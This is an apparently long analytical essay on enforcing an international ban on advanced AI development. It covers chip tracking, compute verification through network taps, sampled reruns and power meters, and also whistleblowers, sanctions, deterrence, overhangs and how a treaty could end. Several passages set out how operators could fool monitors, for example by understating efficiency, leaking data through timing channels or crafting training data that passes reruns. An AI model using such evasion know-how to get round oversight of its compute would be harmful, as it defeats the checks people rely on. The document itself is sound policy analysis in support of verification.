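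Results on narrow tasks are harder to interpret. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained a model with 7 million parameters that beat several much larger language models on a test of visual puzzles. But it could do nothing except puzzles like the ones it had trained on. A more convincing method would learn many unrelated skills from few examples. Researchers could also train it at several small sizes and compare it with a transformer. A large advantage in the smallest runs would support Byrnes. If the advantage appeared only as the runs grew, a training cap would still offer some protection.

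A research ban would prohibit many of these experiments, which its supporters would see as justified because anyone who read a clear positive result would learn where to look for a low-compute route to AGI. Governments could run the tests in secret, but they would then hold the discovery themselves. If nobody ran them, the first evidence of such a route might be a working system.

A shortage of chips also would not slow the theoretical work that might lead to such a discovery. The participant who fears an efficient algorithm says that computing power is "basically useless" for the research that Byrnes and MIRI do, and probably will be for decades. The participant sees this as an advantage, since chip controls would hold back the large laboratories but not these more cautious researchers. However, the controls would not hold back less cautious theorists either.

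All this makes a small group the hardest case for any ban. It needs no factory or foreign supplier, and it may need no more equipment than a university department or a group of video-game enthusiasts already owns. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their study of enforcement.

Governments could still make the discovery less likely. Suppose such a method exists, and today's researchers would have a 5% chance of finding it each year. This figure is illustrative, as nobody knows the true one. Over fifty years, their chance would be 92%. If a ban removed 90% of research effort and the yearly chance fell in proportion, the fifty-year chance would be 22%. If it removed 99%, the chance would be about 2.5%. The chance would fall less than this if the few who carried on were the people most likely to succeed, or if they had AI agents to help them search.

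## How violations would be found

Inspectors would be most likely to catch violations that need a lot of chips. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A propose similar steps: record new chips, find existing ones, move them to declared sites, and check what they compute there. These steps wouldn't catch a researcher who needs only a laptop, so governments enforcing a research ban would also have to watch people.

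### Recording, finding and moving the chips

Few factories make advanced chips, so recording production is the easiest step. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the United States and China would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. The auditors could compare a factory's figures with its suppliers'. An H100, for example, needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a factory bought 5 million stacks and declared 900,000 chips, it would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips.

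Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of bookkeeping. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors regularly check the accounts on site. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. In 1994, for example, it emerged that a Japanese fuel plant had about 70 kilograms of plutonium stuck inside its equipment, more than eight times what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. But chips hidden in a warehouse could be harder to detect because they don't give off radiation as plutonium does.

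Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, public information and data on electricity use. They would also allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands to visit a suspicious site in another. Electricity data would help find only large sites. With cooling, 10,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts, but the 16 that the proposal would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility would use about 22 kilowatts, the same as one street charger for electric cars.

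Once the chips were in declared sites, inspectors could count them and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this needs no new technology, but countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

The alternative is to verify each chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. CNAS proposed that the United States require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in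 China. In late 2025 Nvidia announced optional location software, which smugglers presumably would not install.

Chips also wear out, and a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken. If 1% of 200 million chips failed each year, owners would write off 2 million, more than the 1.5 million that China might hide at the start of a deal. Inspectors would have to collect the broken chips or watch their owners destroy them.

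### Whether governments could trace 98.5% of chips

The claim that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips is weaker for chips outside the largest data centres, because it relies on sales records to trace them. A sales record identifies the buyer, who may have passed the chips on, as many did in the smuggling that Epoch AI studied.

The percentage also depends on whose chips are counted. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in inspected sites, but the underlying estimate is for the world's chips. On Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the missing 1.5% of the world's chips were all in China, inspectors would have found only about 83% of China's chips. The number of hidden chips is the same either way, so a covert project would be no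 faster. But American officials might find it harder to sign a treaty if they knew that a sixth of China's chips could be missing.

Governments could test how complete their records were by running a second search. Suppose they compiled a list of AI clusters from sales records, then looked separately for unusual electricity use and found 1,000 clusters, of which 950 were already on the list. The list would then cover about 95% of clusters. This estimate would be too high if the same owners hid from both searches, as a competent intelligence service would try to do.

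### Checking what the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking compliance into four questions. Did the declared computation happen as described? Does it follow the rules? Does it account for everything that known data centres did? Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites?

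*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that a developer's total training computation, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about whether the developer is complying. This is partly because each attempt a model makes at a task during training is itself inference. A data centre that truthfully reported doing only inference could therefore be producing material for a secret training run elsewhere.

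Inspectors would do better to rerun a small sample of the work. A device on the network cables would copy the traffic between groups of chips and reduce it to hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The operator would hand over the hashes before knowing which ones the inspectors would pick. For each one picked, the operator would have to produce the original data and program, and a separate secure computer would rerun the program. If the results did not match, the chips had been doing something other than the work the operator presented.

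A small sample is enough because a training run involves so many steps. If inspectors reran one computation in 10,000, an operator who falsified 10,000 of them would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsified 50,000 would have a 99.3% chance. *Fides*, an open-source test of the idea, simulates a device that slips one training step into each batch of inference work. The chance of catching it is about 46% per batch and more than 99.7% after ten batches. Because *Fides* uses simulated chip activity, it tests the arithmetic and cryptography but not whether anyone can collect reliable data from real chips.

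Matching results would show only that the operator had declared the work honestly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which develops a method for proving that a cluster ran no undeclared work, explicitly does not address whether the declared work is allowed. A developer could truthfully declare a small experiment on a weather model but be running it to test a new way of training language models.

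Governments could also slow training directly by replacing the cables between server racks with slower ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests cables that carry 100 megabytes a second, compared with about 400 gigabytes now. Sending an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take nearly three hours instead of 2.5 seconds. But the hundredfold saving from Google DeepMind's method for distant sites would cut that to less than two minutes, so slow cables would be much less effective against a developer who had prepared for them.

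The same analysis considers wiping the racks' memory periodically, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress. To do this reliably, inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory, which may not be possible. In an early test, engineers took about a day to wipe one rack and apparently still left more than 100 terabytes uncleared.

### Six ways to check compliance

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to detecting violations. One uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people.

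| Approach | What it could detect | What it could miss | Whether it exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The programs, models and data that a chip uses | Activity on chips that lack the features or have been sabotaged | Basic versions are common, but none is secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Work that sends little data, or messages hidden in the timing of signals | In a pilot |
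| Sensors such as power meters | Computation that the declared work does not explain | Secret work passed off as inefficiency | Power meters exist, but the full method is unproven |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows about | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not agree | Well-rehearsed lies | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Small groups that buy and send little | Yes |

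Features inside the chip could give the most precise evidence, but each country would have to trust the other's chipmakers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold in China, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Governments might also have to replace chips they could not secure. Taps and sensors would avoid some of this difficulty because engineers could fit them to existing machines.

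An operator could hide computing work from power meters by understating how efficiently the declared work runs. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips could run at 40% of its theoretical speed, but the operator claimed only 30%. The declared work would need just three-quarters of the cluster, leaving the equivalent of 25,000 chips for something else. Inspectors would need their own estimate of how efficiently each kind of work can run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

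*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that with serious effort, governments could verify AI development in data centres within a few years. One of its schemes would need purpose-built checking devices in data centres and a mutually verified data centre that could analyse confidential information. Baker and colleagues rely less on any single facility and more on overlapping methods, including some that need little preparation. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile AI devices in weapons. Drones are unlikely to be used to train AGI, but an army could claim that missing chips had gone into its drones, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

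### Cost and readiness

The equipment would be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the Kokotajlo interview, the first set of hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Companies would also lose some computing time to reruns and memory wipes, and most of that loss would fall on users who had done nothing wrong.

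Estimates of how long the technology will take are less consistent. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who has recommended grants to organisations working on it, expects it to take one or two years. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to evade the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

Some of this work has begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the company's pilot of network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and a testbed run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in making the field sound promising. Yet by its own grades, as reported by *Fides*, only four of the 17 engineering tasks its approach needs are active,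 and most of the others have not started or are not on track. The reported grades add up to 18, so the exact split is unreliable, but they make Alexander's figure of one to two years look optimistic.

Governments that signed a treaty in 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on people counting chips and on MIRI's fallback of switching off machines that nobody could check. They could do both quickly, but ordinary users would lose access to more AI than if reliable devices could check the machines.

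### Finding forbidden research

One of the main arguments for monitoring chips is that AI developers cannot do without them (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). This argument is much weaker for research on methods. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that verification would not intrude on smaller work. For smaller projects, inspectors would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

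UN inspectors in Iraq found it hard to rely on interviews. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, but the first scientists they approached would speak only with an Iraqi official present. The inspectors could not tell whether the scientists were hiding weapons or were afraid of their own government. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles left. Iraq had been unable to prove this, and Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main challenges for verifying AI agreements.

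Interviewing researchers on a large scale would also produce many false suspects. Suppose inspectors questioned 5,000 researchers, ten of whom were working on a secret project. If the interviews exposed 80% of those ten but also wrongly implicated 5% of the others, the inspectors would have eight real suspects and about 250 false ones. Better lie detectors might reduce the errors, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

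Whistleblowers can provide documents and names, and governments could pay them well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report major frauds 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and in 2023 it awarded one person nearly $279 million. A treaty organisation could offer a fixed reward, along with asylum for the informant's family. This would work much better against large projects than small ones, and a person working alone would have no colleagues to report them. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 200 informed staff would have an 87% chance of being exposed, and a group of five would have a 5% chance.

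Rewards would also attract people with invented stories. An Iraqi engineer with the codename Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. American officials had relied on his account even though they couldn't question him properly, because German intelligence was protecting its source.

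Intelligence agencies can watch another country without asking permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they found a violation, so other governments would have to take their word for it. Agencies would also have little to look for if a few researchers worked offline on machines they already owned. They could start with people known to have the right skills, but they would miss a gifted student who wasn't yet known.

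One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan wants the United States and China to post officials to each other's laboratories. These officials could get to know the staff in a way that visiting inspectors could not, but they would not see research done in someone's home.

Inspectors would have more evidence if a forbidden method were used in a training run they were monitoring. To show that a medium-sized run used only approved methods, as MIRI's draft requires, the developer could register the code and data in advance and save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would then rerun the training between randomly chosen copies and the ones that followed, and check whether they got the same model. Chips might eventually do part of this automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that could report which data and training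 techniques a developer had used while keeping other details private.

Rerunning 1% of a training run at the draft's upper limit would take 16 H100s about 18 days. If the developer had saved 1,000 intervals and used a forbidden method in 50 of them, inspectors who reran ten intervals at random would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of those 50.

A developer could use forbidden research to write unusually effective training text, then register the text as ordinary material. The rerun would still match perfectly. Baker and colleagues count code and data designed to fool such reruns as another open problem. Below 10²² FLOP, there would be no monitored run to check.

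### Combining several imperfect checks

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose inspectors rerun parts of training runs, interview staff, pay whistleblowers and receive intelligence reports, and each check has a 40% chance of catching a given violation. The 40% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figures. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the chance of detection is about 87%.

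Now suppose that one precaution could defeat all four checks at once. A state might put the project on a closed military base, where inspectors could not enter and staff could not easily leave or contact foreigners. Much of the secrecy around Biopreparat worked this way. Let s be the chance that such a precaution succeeds. If each check still catches 40% of violations overall, it must catch 0.4/(1 − s) of them when the precaution fails. The chance of detection is then:

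(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.4/(1 − s))⁴]

| Chance that one precaution defeats every check | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the bottom row, four checks are no better than one. A government that already had interviews and a whistleblower programme would therefore gain more from checking foreign memory suppliers' sales than from interviewing more staff. Even if the state being inspected silenced its own workers, it could not change records held in South Korea.

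More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the four checks raised a false alarm about an honest country in 5% of years, that country would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm each year and an 87% chance over ten years. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by requiring two checks to agree before accusing a country, but they would then miss more real violations.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

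A device that can read the traffic in a data centre might also copy a company's model, its customers' conversations or an army's plans, so a government might reasonably refuse to let a rival install one. Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and propose vetting the devices thoroughly and restricting what they can do.

Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, each country's inspectors counted the warheads on the other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. For AI, Amodo similarly proposes that the parties agree on a few claims to check and keep the model's parameters, training data and customer data hidden.

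In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya proposes keeping each device simple enough for both sides to examine physically. The device would only collect evidence, and a separate group of computers would do the complicated analysis. The country under inspection would fit its own passive taps to the device's output, so it could see every bit sent to the inspectors and check that the device was behaving as agreed. The inspectors could then use processors that only they trusted, and the two countries would not have to build a chip together.

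Some information could still leak, for instance through tiny changes in the timing of messages. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text would take less than half a minute, and a page might be enough to explain a new training method or a military plan. These safeguards therefore protect models much better than they protect ideas. Some countries might keep their most secret military computers out of the agreement for this reason, and their rivals would then have to worry about what those computers were doing.

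### When nobody acts on the evidence

Even perfect inspections could not make governments act on the evidence. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but includes no decision procedures.

Governments have been reluctant to use inspection powers they already have. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and allows any member to demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory. In its first 25 years no member did so, although several accused others of violations. A government may fear that the inspectors will find nothing, that the accused country will retaliate with a demand of its own, or that the dispute will damage relations it needs for other purposes.

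One answer is to decide some questions in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that nobody would have to prove what inspectors had been kept from seeing. It could also require random inspections, so that governments would not have to accuse anyone before inspectors could visit. These rules would not settle a case in which a country let inspectors in and then offered an innocent explanation for what they found, as Iran did at Natanz.

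## Responding to violations, and how long a ban could last

Governments that accept the evidence of a violation still have to choose a response. They can prosecute violators at home. They can respond to another country by imposing sanctions, cutting off its supply of chips, or sabotaging or bombing its computers. A ban will last only if these threats stay believable and people keep accepting the controls that come with it.

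### Penalties, sanctions and force

Each government that joined MIRI's draft treaty would have to punish forbidden research on its own territory. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also propose giving researchers a secure way to report a dangerous method they had found by accident, because an honest scientist might otherwise keep quiet for fear of prosecution.

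Criminal law is of little use against a government's own secret project. Under the draft, a government accused by another state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council called for an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

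However, the council could make such decisions only by consensus. As its founding members, the United States and China could each apparently veto an inspection of their own sites or a finding against themselves, so the formal procedure would be effective mainly against weaker countries.

If one of the two cheated, the other would have to rely on what the draft calls protective actions, which any member with credible evidence could take on its own. These include cyberattacks on the offending project, seizing its chips and military strikes on its hardware. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first, except in an emergency. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a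 nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might do so anyway.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, is a less encouraging precedent. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

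Bombing a data centre would destroy chips, but the developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere and resume work once it had replacement chips. Replacing 500,000 H100s would require about as many chips as smugglers brought into China in all of 2025. Force would therefore cause the longest delay in a country that could neither buy nor make more chips.

### Deterrence without a ban

Some strategists think threats alone could hold countries back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Because every state would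 expect this, none would try. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

Critics object that such threats are much more ambiguous than nuclear ones. Work on superintelligence looks like ordinary AI development, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable, and nobody knows which training run would give a country a decisive lead. A government that waited for proof might wait too long, so it would be tempted to strike early. Its rival might see an attack on a power station as the start of a war. MIRI's researchers share this concern, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists war between great powers among the main catastrophic risks from AI.

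Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is running a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 70% of the time if the project existed and 5% of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project was real would be about 61%, so a government that attacked on every alarm would hit an innocent country nearly four times in ten.

A treaty would reduce this ambiguity, because an undeclared cluster or a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be a violation whatever its owner intended. The threat of force would then support a rule that both sides had accepted. Carrying out that threat against a country with nuclear weapons would still be dangerous.

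### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

A threat deters cheating only if the other country can act before the cheater gains its advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the time available to respond changes during a pause. Gan measures this time from the start of the cheater's secret advance and subtracts any time the other country needs to restart its own programme.

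In the main example, two countries stop improving their AI when the leader is six months ahead. If the follower starts cheating right away, it needs 12 months to catch up. Closing the gap takes longer than six months because the follower had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months, though neither is allowed to use it to improve its AI. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7.

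Gan gives each outcome a value. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, honesty pays as long as

2.5 ≥ (1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0

which requires p to be at least 32%. Inspectors find violations at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to 0.056, and the window must then be at least 6.9 months long. In the example it falls below that after month 18.9, and the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

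| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| As in the main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | Never |

The calculation applies only up to month 31.8, because a follower that cheated after that could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The dates also depend on the model's assumptions. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would fail after month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the standard monitoring cost. Verified safety research by both countries would extend cooperation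 to month 25.5 by making it worth more to each.

A 32% chance of being caught would also deter only a government that weighs the odds as assumed in the model, since 68% of secret attempts would go undetected. The threat to restart might also not be credible. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much more pessimistic estimates of the danger, a country that catches its rival cheating at the start of the pause prefers to keep waiting, because joining the race would probably end in catastrophe. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, but under these estimates cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before the window has become too short.

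The window shrinks because the stock of chips grows, so governments could try to stop that growth. If computing power stopped growing, Gan's equations give the follower a catch-up time of about 15 months, whenever it starts. The agreement would then no longer run out at the standard cost of monitoring, but it would still fail at double that cost, because Gan separately assumes that the follower has only 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader.

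Freezing the stock of chips could leave some factories open to replace those that wore out. MIRI's draft would not freeze the stock. It would ban research on better chips but let factories keep making existing designs, so the window would keep shrinking, though probably more slowly. Even a complete freeze would not stop secret improvements in methods.

### Whether a long ban needs a police state

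Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that as computing gets cheaper, a ban could last for decades only by becoming oppressive. Based on estimates of the brain's computing power, he thinks people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade.

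Better methods would lower the cost further, and Barnett thinks they come mostly from small experiments and shared ideas. To stop such experiments and sharing, governments would need worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress what most people regard as free speech. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He points out that governments have not managed to close tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, although he calls this uncertain. He also thinks the damage could outlast the ban, as East Germans' political attitudes outlasted communism.

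Nora Belrose makes the same objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She doubts that a global pause is achievable and would oppose one even if it were, because, she argues, the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect data centres. They answer that tyranny is more likely without a ban, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use public and sharing control among several countries. Their argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

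Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, denies that the controls in Plan A would be oppressive. He compares them with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies have to register, keep records and admit inspectors, and the main result is paperwork. He argues that AI chips should be easier to control because fewer companies make them. He adds that the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are, and that hardly anyone noticed.

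Alexander concedes that Plan A, which he is defending, would have some costs. Chipmaking would become one of the most heavily regulated American industries, governments might have to tax consumer electronics for a time, and companies could no longer train new open-weight models after 2030. MIRI's draft would also police researchers and place foreign auditors inside some organisations. The Xanax example does not show what effects those additional measures would have.

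Another writer, on a forum for people concerned about AI, replies that ordinary regulation could stall AI while the rest of society carried on. After 1978, American companies did not begin building another nuclear reactor until 2013. Regulation helped make new plants uneconomic, and this did not require a police state. The writer argues that innovation usually depends on a few clusters of talent and money, which do not simply move abroad when a government crushes them. If AI became a dead end, investors and researchers would move to other fields, and methods would improve much more slowly than Barnett assumes.

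Rising costs and weak demand for electricity also held back nuclear power. Utilities could burn coal and gas instead, but a company that wanted AGI would have no comparable substitute. Reactors have also stayed large and expensive, and people cannot build them at home.

### How small the regulated machines would become

Much of this disagreement is about how much hardware AGI needs. As long as it needs a large data centre, inspectors can concentrate on a few hundred companies. If an ordinary computer were enough, they would have to search homes, and enforcement would be more like that of the rules on cocaine than those on Xanax. Alexander himself blames the cocaine rules for no-knock raids and drug cartels.

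The table gives estimates of how long it would be until one gaming computer could train an AGI within a year. The estimates assume that training an AGI with today's methods would take a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-4.5, that a gaming computer is a sixth as fast as an H100, and that memory is no obstacle.

| Improvement in methods per year | Computing gets cheaper as before | Hardware stops improving |
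|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 years | 15 years |
| 1.5× | 24 years | 40 years |
| 1.1× | 43 years | 170 years |

The top row supports Barnett. If research continued at its recent pace, governments would have to police homes within about 15 years or let the ban fail. The bottom row supports his critics, but in the earlier illustration, slowing the progress of methods that much would take a 99% cut in research effort. Governments would have to watch thousands of researchers closely to avoid watching billions of people later. A research ban takes away some liberty at the start, and how much depends on whether most researchers stop willingly.

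Plan A also accounts for cheaper hardware. Alexander reports its estimate that someone would need to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments could limit it or require designs that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s. But the share of devices needed also falls as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the share would drop to around 0.1% after four years, so this safeguard also depends on slowing research.

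Alexander was less optimistic about very long bans in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He expected that people would eventually be able to train an AI on almost any computer, and that governments would then have to either restrict all computing or accept AI. He thought a ban might still delay AI by a few decades.

### Why a ten-year ban may gain less than ten years

When a ban ends, developers can use whatever chips and ideas have accumulated during it. Researchers call this accumulation an overhang. Suppose AGI needs a million times the computation of today's largest training run. Without a ban, it would arrive in about five years at the growth rates used earlier. Suppose instead that governments hold training runs at today's size for ten years and then lift the ban completely. The table gives the delay to AGI.

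| Improvement in methods during the ban | No growth in the stock of chips | Stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 7.4 years |
| 1.5× a year | 8.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 3× a year | 5.9 years | 4.9 years |

In the last case, developers could train AGI as soon as the ban ended. These figures assume that developers could use every stored chip at once, which would be difficult in practice. The figures also don't account for safety. After a ten-year ban, AI might improve more in a few months than it otherwise would have in years, leaving researchers little time to study each new model.

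Matthew Barnett thinks governments could keep extending a ban because they fear such a jump. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a permanent phase-out. He also doubts that anyone could prove an AI safe, since the main worry is that it might hide its intentions. An overhang could therefore make a ban last longer if governments stay in control of it, but shorten the delay if the ban collapses.

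Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, criticises Plan A for building up "dry tinder". If the deal broke down after years of growth in computing power, each side would have a huge stock of chips and a strong incentive to use them before the other side used its own.

One proposed remedy is to build new data centres so that governments could destroy them quickly if the agreement failed. Scher and colleagues mention related options that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Chips could also require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could put their largest data centres on neutral territory, where other countries could seize them.

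Such measures would remove much of the danger, but they would also create new risks. Hospitals and banks would depend on machines that a foreign government, or a hacker who gained control of the switches, could turn off. In a crisis, each country might also want to disable the other's chips before losing its own.

### Deciding when to stop

Most people who propose a ban expect it to end one day, but existing treaties offer few models for ending a ban deliberately. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for lapsing entirely. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

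A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but it might arrive before AI was safe. Developers could also spend the ban's last years preparing for it to end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. By then, Japanese designers had begun work on the *Yamato*, which became the heaviest battleship ever built. A shipyard laid its keel in November 1937.

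Governments could instead ask a council of experts to decide when the danger had passed. This would track the real risk more closely, but the experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. A government that disagreed would feel it had lost control of its own policy and might refuse to join. Finke also considers ending the ban once a list of specific technical problems had been solved, such as proving mathematically that an AI will not produce harmful output. Companies would then work to satisfy the wording of the list, whether or not their systems had become safer.

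Finke recommends combining a fixed period of limits with conditions for relaxing them. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that period to work out what developers must show before the limits are relaxed. Governments would then raise the cap on training in steps. This puts off the hardest question until people know more, but countries would have to sign without knowing what the conditions will be.

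Both Finke and MIRI would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but they disagree about how much notice it should give. Finke suggests four months, the time one company took to build a frontier data centre. The period is short because an outsider might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would need to respond quickly. MIRI wants 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

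A country that wants to leave may not respect either rule. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day of notice. Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal, but this did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

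### Technologies that people have held back

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys technologies that states delayed or gave up. Sweden, for example, had the scientists and much of the equipment to make atomic bombs by the 1960s, but it chose not to and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Cases of this kind are hard to count fairly. A survey will miss some because people forget many technologies that nobody built, and it may include projects that failed for other reasons. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The reactor's shielding was very heavy, and long-range missiles had made the aircraft unnecessary. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would give up something that worked and that they badly wanted.

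Matthew Barnett notes that some temporary bans were soon lifted, such as biologists' 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the American government's 2014 pause on funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others have lasted, including bans on human cloning and the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

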